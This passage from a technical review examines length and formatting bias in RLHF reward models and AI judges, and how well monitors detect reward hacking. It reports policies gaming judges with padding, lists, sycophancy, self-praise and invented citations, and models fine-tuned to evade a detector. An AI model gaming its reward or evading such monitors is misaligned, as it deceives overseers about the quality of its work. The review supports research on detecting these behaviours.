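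Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 on every prompt, and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds are then 0.2, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate drops to 40%.

The correction removed most of the benefit of longer answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in rank. A Mistral model trained with DPO went from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

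Dubois and colleagues also tried something closer to bucketing. They calculated separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averaged the two. The average became unreliable when one group was small. They could raise this score by 40.8 points by cutting GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, compared with 8.5 points for the regression-based score. The sparse buckets on WebGPT have the same weakness.

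LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to the human votes in Chatbot Arena. It added terms for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry regression the site already used to rank models. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, a coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time.

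Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore due to the length of the answers that contain them. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emoji to the regression, the length coefficient was still 0.238.

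These regressions can also estimate how much of a training gain is due to length, if someone scores the same model before and after training. If the raw win rate rises by 20 points and the length-controlled rate by 12, length accounts for about 40% of the gain. *AdaDPO* (2026) similarly uses the gap between the two win rates to measure how far a training method exploits length.

The effect of the length correction depends on the opponent, however. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), the correction lowered one DPO model's win rate against GPT-4o from 37.6% to 37.0%, but raised its win rate against an older GPT-4 from 54.1% to 66.4%. The result also depends on the assumed relation between length and score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections for reward models because many assume this relation is linear.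 AlpacaEval uses a more flexible tanh curve, but that shape is also an assumption.

Regression also has the same causal problem as bucketing. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and gives the example that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. Setting the length term to zero can remove some of the credit for that explanation.

### Has the share held on newer models?

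The 2023 share has not held up as a general figure. None of the newer experiments below repeats the bucket calculation, but two sets come close to a direct test by training one policy normally and another with an incentive for shorter answers, then comparing how much each improves.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained Qwen3 models with GRPO against a reward model and scored them, without correcting for length, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash and averaged the scores from three benchmarks. They also tried replacing the reward model with two kinds of AI judge, one that checked answers against a list of criteria and one that gave an overall score. Each cell below gives the value before training, after ordinary training, and after training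 with the incentive for shorter answers.

| Source | Policy and reward | Mean length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | Qwen3-4B, reward model | 1,139 / 2,374 / 1,377 | 66.6 / 85.8 / 85.9 |
| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | Qwen3-8B, reward model | 1,171 / 2,343 / 1,178 | 77.2 / 90.6 / 92.8 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reward model | 3,792 / 4,207 / 2,845 | 20.5 / 32.0 / 32.3 |
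| Weng and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash, reward model | 6,571 / 7,199 / 4,904 | 43.0 / 60.3 / 60.0 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, judge with criteria | 3,792 / 4,125 / 2,960 | 20.5 / 27.0 / 27.0 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, judge with overall score | 3,792 / 4,248 / 3,016 | 20.5 / 24.5 / 24.5 |

Nearly all of the gain remained in every row. In the last four, the restrained policies wrote less than they had before training, although those counts include the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. In 2023, by contrast, every attempt by Singhal and colleagues to restrain length during PPO lowered the reward. Better reward models may partly explain the difference, since the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length.

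The table shows that these policies didn't need extra length to improve, but the ordinary runs may still have gained from it, because two policies can reach the same score in different ways. Qwen3-4B may have, since under ordinary GRPO its Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. With the incentive for shorter answers, the AlpacaEval figure rose to 44.1% instead. Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks with or without the incentive.

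Newer DPO results also point to gains beyond length. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), ordinary DPO raised a supervised model's raw Arena-Hard win rate from 9.9% to 38.5% while its average answer shrank from 1,254 to 921 tokens. For a model that started with more instruction training, the win rate rose from 37.6% to 54.0% and the average answer shrank from 580 to 533 tokens. Growth in average length can't explain either improvement. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), however, found that training on GPT-4o's preference labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on labels that simply favored the larger of two models. It suggests that this extra length is why the GPT-4o version did poorly on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

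A policy that gives longer answers can still score higher after correcting for length. *GIFT* (2025) compared a new training method with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The new method's answers averaged 4,291 tokens, against 2,203 for GRPO, and its length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 48.8% against 35.3%.

With AI judges, the effect of length varies with the judge and the setup. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and rewarded them with a judge's score. Without a length control, answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference answers, and the models made large apparent gains, which the paper considers consistent with gaming the judge through length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two judges as the source of reward. The policy trained with the judge that had learned from written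 human feedback won more often and wrote shorter answers than the other policy.

Length growth also depends on whether the reward is updated during training. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the learned reward stayed fixed, but only from 553 to 648 when it was updated as the policy changed.

A gain that survives length control may still come with losses elsewhere. In the ordinary GLM-4.7-Flash run by Weng and colleagues, the creative writing score from an AI judge rose from 47.5 to 80.6, while the score on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow verifiable instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. With the incentive for shorter answers, the final scores were nearly the same, at 81.8 and 39.0. Average length had risen by less than 10%, so a length monitor with a 20% threshold would not have flagged the drop in IFBench.

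## When does a rise in length or formatting mean exploitation rather than improvement?

Policies can improve while their answers get longer, shorter or more heavily formatted, so drift alone doesn't show that a run has gone wrong. Drift is evidence of exploitation only if the judge rewards the change in length or formatting more than informed people do, and nothing else explains the change.

Both conditions affect how often an alarm is correct. In the earlier example of 100 checkpoints, 10% of the 80 clean ones set off the alarm, and two-thirds of all alarms were correct. If innocent drift raised that 10% to 40%, only a third of alarms would be correct.

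The human baseline has to come from informed people. Hurried readers may like a confident, padded answer for the same reasons the judge does, so a baseline built from them would share the judge's flaw.

### Paired answers that differ in one feature

Ordinary preference data can't show how much people value a feature, because longer or more technical answers usually differ in content too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. GPT-4o answered a query, then rewrote its answer to amplify the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

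The study tested five features on 100 queries each. The queries for length, structure and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries asked about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because it required expert knowledge.

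The table shows how often four reward models and the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature amplified | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (mainly lists) | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% |

A rise in length is the clearest reason to suspect exploitation, because these reward models usually scored the padded answer higher, while people usually preferred the shorter one. The reward models favored structured answers as often as people did, so a policy that added lists would on average have been giving people what they wanted. Jargon is a less clear case. The reward models overrated it compared with people, but they still scored the plainer answer higher slightly more than half the time, so they would not have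 pushed a policy toward jargon on most queries.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often the reward models and the human majority disagreed on individual pairs, which is different from the gap between their preference rates in the table. The disagreement rate was about 15% for structure and above 50% for vagueness and jargon. Two raters who each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, regardless of the query, would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The 15% for structure is therefore only a little better than chance, and it mostly reflects a shared preference for lists rather than an ability to distinguish when a list is useful. For jargon, unrelated choices at the rates in the table would disagree on 48.5% of pairs, so the models' choices did essentially nothing to predict people's.

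The result for sycophancy depended on the type of judge. Reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did. Three AI judges that compared the answers directly (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so a rise in agreement markers would be more suspicious in a run that used one of them. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

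The pairs don't fully isolate the features they are meant to test. In the published example for length, the longer answer also adds details, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day. The published vague answer is broken into labeled topics, so its structure may explain some of its appeal to the reward model. The human verdicts are also less reliable for some features. After the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, the reported agreement rate implies that all three annotators agreed on only 14 of 89 length pairs, compared with 56 of 98 vagueness pairs. The average preference for shorter answers is still well supported, but the verdict on any single length pair is weak evidence.

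The experiment also shows why developers shouldn't take the human baseline from ordinary preference labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. In the controlled pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. Different annotators and queries may explain part of the gap, but jargon in ordinary data also tends to come with other things that people value.

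### The gap differs from judge to judge

Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that people and GPT-4 both favored longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which people did not. In votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a 20% difference. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239, a 36% difference. People and GPT-4 judged different answers, though, so the gap between these percentages may not come only from their preferences.

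Zhang and colleagues then tested the models more directly by removing only one format from an answer. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the formatted version 87% of the time for emojis, 87% for links, 90% for bold text and 76% for lists. But the reward model FsfairX preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time, while the critic model Skywork-Critic preferred it 97% of the time. If emojis multiplied in a run trained against Skywork-Critic, exploitation would therefore be the first explanation to consider, but the same increase in a run against FsfairX would probably have another cause.

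More recent measurements also vary widely. *Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, identifies candidate biases from cases where a judge and people disagreed, then edits answers on which they had agreed and counts how often the judge changes its choice. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports the rates from the November 2026 preprint. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across judges, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The averages for other edits were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

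A reversal rate doesn't show which way a judge leans, since a judge that sometimes rewards extra length and sometimes punishes it can reverse often with no overall preference. GPT-4o may be such a judge. Soumik measured the direction in *Judging the Judges*, with positive scores for favoring longer answers and negative scores for favoring shorter ones. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Style bias, mostly a preference for markdown over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. People may share some of that preference, as they did in the structure pairs.

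Judges also reverse some verdicts through inconsistency alone, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the number of changes expected by chance. Across twelve tests, including answer order and emotional tone, GPT-4o changed 8.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. The median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7, so newer models still have the problem.

The evidence on judges' length bias conflicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) included length among twelve biases and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave every judge the same instructions for comparing pairs and reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for each. The judges, instructions and measures differ too much between the papers to tell which result is more typical, so a developer has to test the judge and judging prompt used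 in the run.

### Innocent reasons for longer or more structured answers

Even if a judge overrates length, responses may have grown longer for some other reason. The simplest is a change in the mix of prompts, which the developer can rule out by measuring length on a fixed set of prompts. New training data can still change how the policy responds to those prompts, so the developer should check whether the drift began when the data changed.

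Harder tasks can also make answers longer, because they often need more steps. Many developers raise the difficulty during training, and the policy may then start writing longer answers to easier prompts too. It helps to sort the monitoring prompts by how often the starting model solved them, because growth confined to the hard prompts is easier to justify than the same growth on questions the model could already answer in a sentence.

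The developer should count reasoning and final answer separately because users may never see the reasoning. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before a short reply, so a combined count would rise with the reasoning even if the reply stayed the same.

Longer reasoning can be useful, but it does not prove that the reasoning is better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for signs of self-reflection, such as "wait" and "Aha", in answers to 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, produced them before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced more, but answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. More reasoning is a convincing innocent explanation for a rise in length only if accuracy on held-out problems rises too.

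The main explanation for a rise in markdown, other than exploitation, is that the structure is useful to readers. People strongly preferred structured answers in the paired test, but the questions were short and general, and the preference may not extend to someone asking for advice after a bereavement. The test also compared an answer with a more structured version of itself. People can like the first list and dislike the fifth, while the judge keeps rewarding more. A human preference measured at the start of training therefore doesn't show that people like the level of formatting the policy reaches later, and the developer has to repeat the comparison at that level.

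### Length growth from the optimizer

The training algorithm can lengthen answers even when the reward is accurate. GRPO's original loss divides by response length, which weakens both the penalty for long wrong answers and the reward for long correct ones. As a result, it favors shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, which removes this division and a second one, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That second division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with both versions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a judge's preference for long answers could not have influenced the result.

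Answers got longer in both the GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs as the reward rose, which suggests that some of the growth came with real learning. With ordinary GRPO, length kept rising after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth, and its incorrect answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. A length monitor would probably have flagged the ordinary GRPO run, but it would have been wrong to diagnose exploitation.

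Other algorithms can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues examined PPO code in five open-source projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. A developer therefore has to check the code as well as the algorithm's name. *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains that DAPO instead gives every token in a batch of responses equal weight, but says such changes reduce length bias only partly.

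Training on wrong answers seems to matter most for length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers to school mathematics problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295. The test used only 100 problems, so the 5% rise could be noise, but the pattern is what we would expect from the loss function.

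Harder training data may also lengthen answers because it leads to more wrong attempts. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that these failures create more pressure toward length until the model can solve most of the problems. The argument is incomplete because GRPO measures each reward against the group average. When most attempts in a group fail, each failure gets a smaller penalty, which offsets the larger number of failures.

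If an answer key exists, the developer can check whether the optimizer is the cause by plotting length separately for right and wrong answers. Growth mainly among wrong answers suggests that it is, but a judge that accepts long wrong answers would produce the same pattern. If the correlation between length and reward within each group stayed near zero throughout, the judge was not rewarding length. The most direct test is to repeat part of the run with the same judge and a loss that doesn't divide by length. If the growth disappears, the optimizer was probably responsible.

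### Templated openings that are often truthful

Some drift is hard to classify even after a person has read the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained policies on conversations in which the model could disclose or conceal sensitive information, then asked GPT-4o to look for templated wording in the responses. The Llama models had mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However".

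A monitor that tracked shared openings would have given a strong warning. Yet many of these responses were truthful, so a developer who took the template as a sign of lying would often have been wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high rewards whatever the content. That would count as exploitation even when the answers were true.

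"Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a natural way to begin disclosing bad news, so the phrase may also have spread because honest disclosure earned reward. Removing it from a set of truthful and deceptive responses and scoring them again would help to test this. If the scores fell equally for both kinds, the reward model was rewarding the phrase. If they barely moved, it was probably responding to the disclosure itself.

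### Tests that separate the cases

#### Comparing answers of equal length

The non-length reward gain is one such comparison, but people still have to judge the matched answers to find out whether the remaining gain is real.

Matching on length alone can mislead when length and quality are related. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined a learned score for mathematics solutions. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop was warranted, because accuracy also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14. The fair comparison was between responses to the same problem that were both right or both wrong. Among those, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43, so the score favored short answers more than their accuracy justified.

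The paper then used the score as a reward, with four strengths of length correction. Responses got 35% shorter with no correction, and as the correction increased, their length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%. The paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to the policy exploiting whatever length preference the reward still had. Neither meant that answers were more often correct, so a developer who took shorter answers as a good sign would have misread the uncorrected run.

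#### Cutting or reformatting an answer and scoring it again

The developer can also take a late answer, remove the suspicious feature, and ask both the judge and people to rate the two versions. The evaluator stress test builds a detector from comparisons of this kind. The possible results point to different causes:

| Judge's score after the edit | People's rating after the edit | Likely explanation |
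|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The judge overrates the feature |
| Falls | Falls | The feature was useful |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The drift has another cause, such as the optimizer |
| Stays the same | Falls | The judge undervalues something people want |

The edit has to remove padding without removing substance. Truncating an answer is a poor test because a good judge should penalize a missing conclusion. In Soumik's truncation tests, all five judges, including those that otherwise favored long answers, preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Markdown is easier to remove without changing the substance, although a table turned into a paragraph may be harder to read.

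If a language model does the editing, its own style can affect the score. Rewriting both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, reduces that problem. It also helps to score some unedited answers twice to see how much the judge's score varies by chance.

#### Blind human comparison

The most direct test is to have people compare answers from the starting model and the current checkpoint, in random order and without labels. If the judge rates the new answers much higher and people don't, the gain is suspect, whatever caused the drift.

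Annotators can still see the formatting, so one set of comparisons can't show whether they prefer the content or the presentation. Repeating the comparisons with all formatting removed helps separate the two. If the new checkpoint wins 60% of the comparisons as written and 50% as plain text, people like the presentation but find the content no better. For technical questions, the annotators also need expertise or a reference answer, because otherwise they can miss a fluent mistake as easily as the judge does.

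The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 55% would be hard to tell from no preference. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points. Three judgments on each of 400 pairs would cost about $1,200 at the $1 per judgment that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their annotators. That is affordable once a cheap monitor has raised an alarm, but repeating it at 40 checkpoints would cost $48,000.

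## How well do surface-feature monitors detect exploitation in tests?

To test a surface monitor directly, a researcher would run a length counter and a markdown counter on several training runs, some with exploitation and some without, and compare the alarms with a trusted record of when exploitation began. Two studies each cover about half of this. One evaluates a length count against human labels on 1,200 cases but has no record of when exploitation began. The other has a careful record of this for six runs but doesn't include a length count.

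### The evaluator stress test

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained Llama-3 models of two sizes on four tasks: summarizing, following instructions, handling unsafe requests and answering long questions with citations. With two training methods (DPO and RLHF) and two judges (GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B), this made 32 combinations, and they sampled outputs at ten checkpoints in each. Three people labeled 1,200 cases, and at least two had to agree on each label. Exploitation occurred in 17.1% of cases.

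The stress test edits an answer and checks which edits change the judge's score. Five edits change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headers. Five others reword or condense the content and leave the format alone. Let F be the average drop in the judge's score after the format edits and C the average drop after the content edits. The statistic is

G = F / (F + C + ε)

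where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. G is the share of the total change that comes from format, and the test flags an answer if G exceeds 0.6. Suppose the judge gives an answer 8.0, its reformatted versions 6.5 on average, and its reworded versions 7.5. Then F is 1.5, C is 0.5 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the answer.

G is a ratio, so it ignores the size of the changes. If F is 0.02 and C is 0.01, G is about 0.67 and the test still flags the answer, even though both kinds of edit barely changed the judge's score. The formula also breaks down when rewording raises the score. In the published example of format exploitation, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, so G is about 1.6, outside its intended range of 0 to 1.

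The format edits keep the token count within 5% of the original, so the stress test deliberately leaves out length. Automatic checks reject edits that change the meaning. The false alarm rate was 18.3% when format edits failed these checks, compared with 6.2% at the standard settings.

The full framework combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The other checks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning.

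### Length against costlier detectors

Akter and colleagues compared the framework with simpler methods on the same 1,200 cases. They report only the F1 score for reward-model disagreement, which flags answers that several reward models score differently.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.521 | 0.548 | 0.534 |
| Format features (bullets and headers) | 0.558 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
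| Reward-model disagreement | – | – | 0.687 |
| Framework without the stress test | 0.681 | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| Framework without human-score tracking | 0.692 | 0.721 | 0.706 |
| Full framework | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.734 |

If 17.1% of the 1,200 cases showed exploitation, there were about 205 to find. Length alone would then have caught about 112 of them and raised about 103 false alarms, while the full framework would have caught about 154 and raised about 61 false alarms.

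The length monitor did much better than chance. Flagging every case would give an F1 of about 0.29 (recall 1, precision 0.171), and flagging at random can't beat that on average. But nearly half of the monitor's alarms were false, and it missed nearly half of the exploitation.

Counting format features did only slightly better than counting length. The larger improvement came from methods that query a judge or reward model again. The stress test edits each answer ten times and rescores every version, which takes about 0.8 seconds per answer and adds about 2% to training time. The full framework depends on regular human scores, so the relevant figure for a developer without them is the 0.706 in the fifth row.

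The framework still performed fairly well in new settings. With thresholds set on the smaller Llama model, F1 was 0.741 on a Mistral model and 0.727 on a Qwen model. It fell to 0.709 on kinds of edits the researchers had not used to set the threshold, such as reordering sentences. They don't report these tests for the length baseline, so its threshold may be less portable.

### Is 0.534 an F1 or an AUROC?

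Another table in the paper, which checks whether the stress test is just measuring length, lists the same two numbers, 0.534 and 0.734, as AUROC values rather than F1 scores. The difference matters a lot for length, because 0.534 is a useful F1 at this level of exploitation but is close to chance as an AUROC.

The values 0.534 and 0.734 are probably F1 scores, and the second table, which labels them AUROC, probably has the wrong heading. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean of 0.521 and 0.548 is 0.534, and that of 0.717 and 0.752 is 0.734. It would be an odd coincidence if both AUROC values matched the F1 values to three decimals.

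A rough conversion supports the same conclusion. About 103 false alarms among 995 clean cases is a false alarm rate of about 10%. Plotting that rate against the recall of 55% and joining the point to the two ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.72. An AUROC of 0.534 on the same cases would require a strangely shaped curve, with length separating the cases at one threshold but doing worse than chance over much of the rest.

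The second table may describe a smaller sample, though. It gives a correlation of 0.18 between G and response length, with p = 0.12. With 1,200 cases, a correlation that size would have a p-value far below 0.001, and p = 0.12 implies only about 75 cases. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, doesn't show which sample size is right because it covers only games and simulations.

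The framework's own F1 also appears in two versions. The abstract gives 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, which imply an F1 of 0.763. These figures match the results for one of the 32 combinations, the smaller Llama model trained with DPO on summarization against GPT-4. Other summary tables give an F1 of 0.734. The plain average across the 32 combinations is 0.744, so 0.734 is the better estimate of overall performance.

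These errors make small differences, such as the one between length and format features, hard to trust. But the gap between simple counts and the full framework is too large to be the result of a mislabeled table.

### From single answers to a running average

The length baseline sorts individual answers, while a surface monitor compares averages over hundreds of prompts. The monitor can still detect drift if its error rate is steady, as an imperfect phrase list can.

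The length monitor flagged roughly 55% of exploited answers and 10% of clean ones. At those rates, a rise in exploitation from 5% to 20% of answers would raise the flagged share from about 12% to 19%. With separate samples of 500 answers, that increase is nearly three standard errors.

But if clean answers also get longer, adding more prompts makes a false alarm more likely. The F1 of 0.534 therefore doesn't directly predict how well a monitor would perform on a training run. The monitor could do better when exploitation starts suddenly in an otherwise stable run, or worse when all answers are getting longer.

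### How early was the warning?

Akter and colleagues report a median lead time of three checkpoints out of ten, with the middle half of cases between two and four. They measured lead time from the alarm to the point where people preferred the policy's answers less than half the time. The damage becomes noticeable at that point, but exploitation can start to grow well before it, so an alarm three checkpoints earlier could still come after onset.

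In the summarization runs the researchers describe, the alarm came from the judge's correlation with human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, it fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, with the alarm at checkpoint 4. With Llama-3-70B, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58, with the alarm at checkpoint 3. However, the published protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms until the sixth. Either these alarms came from a later analysis, or the researchers didn't follow the protocol.

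To calculate the correlation between judge and human scores at checkpoint 4, a developer needs human scores for answers from that checkpoint, although Akter and colleagues describe the framework as needing few human labels after calibration. Those scores would already measure quality directly, so the three-checkpoint lead isn't evidence about cheap monitoring. The researchers give no lead time for length or format counts.

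The alarms were still useful for deciding when to intervene. When the framework's alarms triggered a format penalty, a change of judge or a filter on the data, the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, while extra compute without the detector raised it only to 54.2%.

### Recall by type of exploit

To find out what the stress test misses, Akter and colleagues built 150 cases for each of three exploits that survive reformatting. Three people checked each case. The table shows the percentage of cases each detector caught.

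| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation with human scores | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format exploits | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test did well on the exploits it was built to find and poorly on the rest. The framework's recall on sycophancy was 11.7%, not much higher than its false positive rate of about 6% at standard settings. Removing bullets from an answer that sides with the user doesn't change the side it takes, so the format edits have little effect on its score.

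The full framework detected most of these exploits, almost entirely because of the human scores. Without them, a developer would have only the stress test and the reasoning check. The table doesn't report results for length alone, but there is no obvious reason for an invented citation to be longer than a real one.

Akter and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had a description of the stress test and instructions to evade it. The detector's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and its recall from 78.6% to 68.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. A length count would presumably be easier to evade, because a policy only has to stop writing longer answers.

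### Injecting a bias to create a known onset

The stress test shows which answers people consider exploitative, but not when a policy began to exploit its judge. To study timing, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced CHERRL, a training setup that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer against the task's criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

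They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each dataset they tried four biases, one per run:

- Lexical: particular words or phrases, such as the "empower" family on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: blessings and polite, reassuring closings.
- Self-praise: statements that the answer is good or meets the request.
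- Format: a rigid structure in three parts.

The researchers determined onset from the average gap between the biased reward and the clean reward, and the share of top-scoring answers in which a pattern-matching script found the feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps, then found the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the reference onset, with the earliest and latest results as a range.

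The thresholds for the gap were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers have earned it, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. The reference onset therefore comes when the exploit is already established, so a script counting the right phrase could raise the alarm earlier. For example, if the phrase appeared in 2% of baseline answers, a rise to 8% on 500 prompts would exceed four standard errors.

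Exploitation emerged in six of the eight runs. The table lists those six by onset, with the range in brackets. The last two columns show where two detectors placed the onset.

| Dataset and bias | Reference onset | Odds ratio | Log-reading agent | Step-wise monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | no alarm |
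| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

The exploitation made the model worse at the tasks it was training for. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The decline may not show up on a general benchmark. After self-praise training on VerInstruct, the Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5, while the score for following verifiable instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

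### Why some exploits started early

The researchers explain the timing with an odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps. It compares the odds that the feature appears in successful answers with the odds that it appears in unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no association with success. If a closing phrase appears in 20% of successful answers, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If it appears in 10% of unsuccessful answers, the odds are about 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

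Within each dataset, the policy started exploiting features with higher ratios sooner. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, so training the model to succeed at the task initially discouraged it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The lexical and tone features had ratios close to 1 and rose sharply within about 120 steps.

The explanation is plausible but rests on six runs. It also depends on the window used to calculate the odds ratio. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, which would predict an earlier onset for format, but format's onset came about 200 steps later than the lexical bias's. The odds ratio doesn't yet look reliable enough to predict onset in a new run, although this comparison isn't decisive because the two runs used different datasets.

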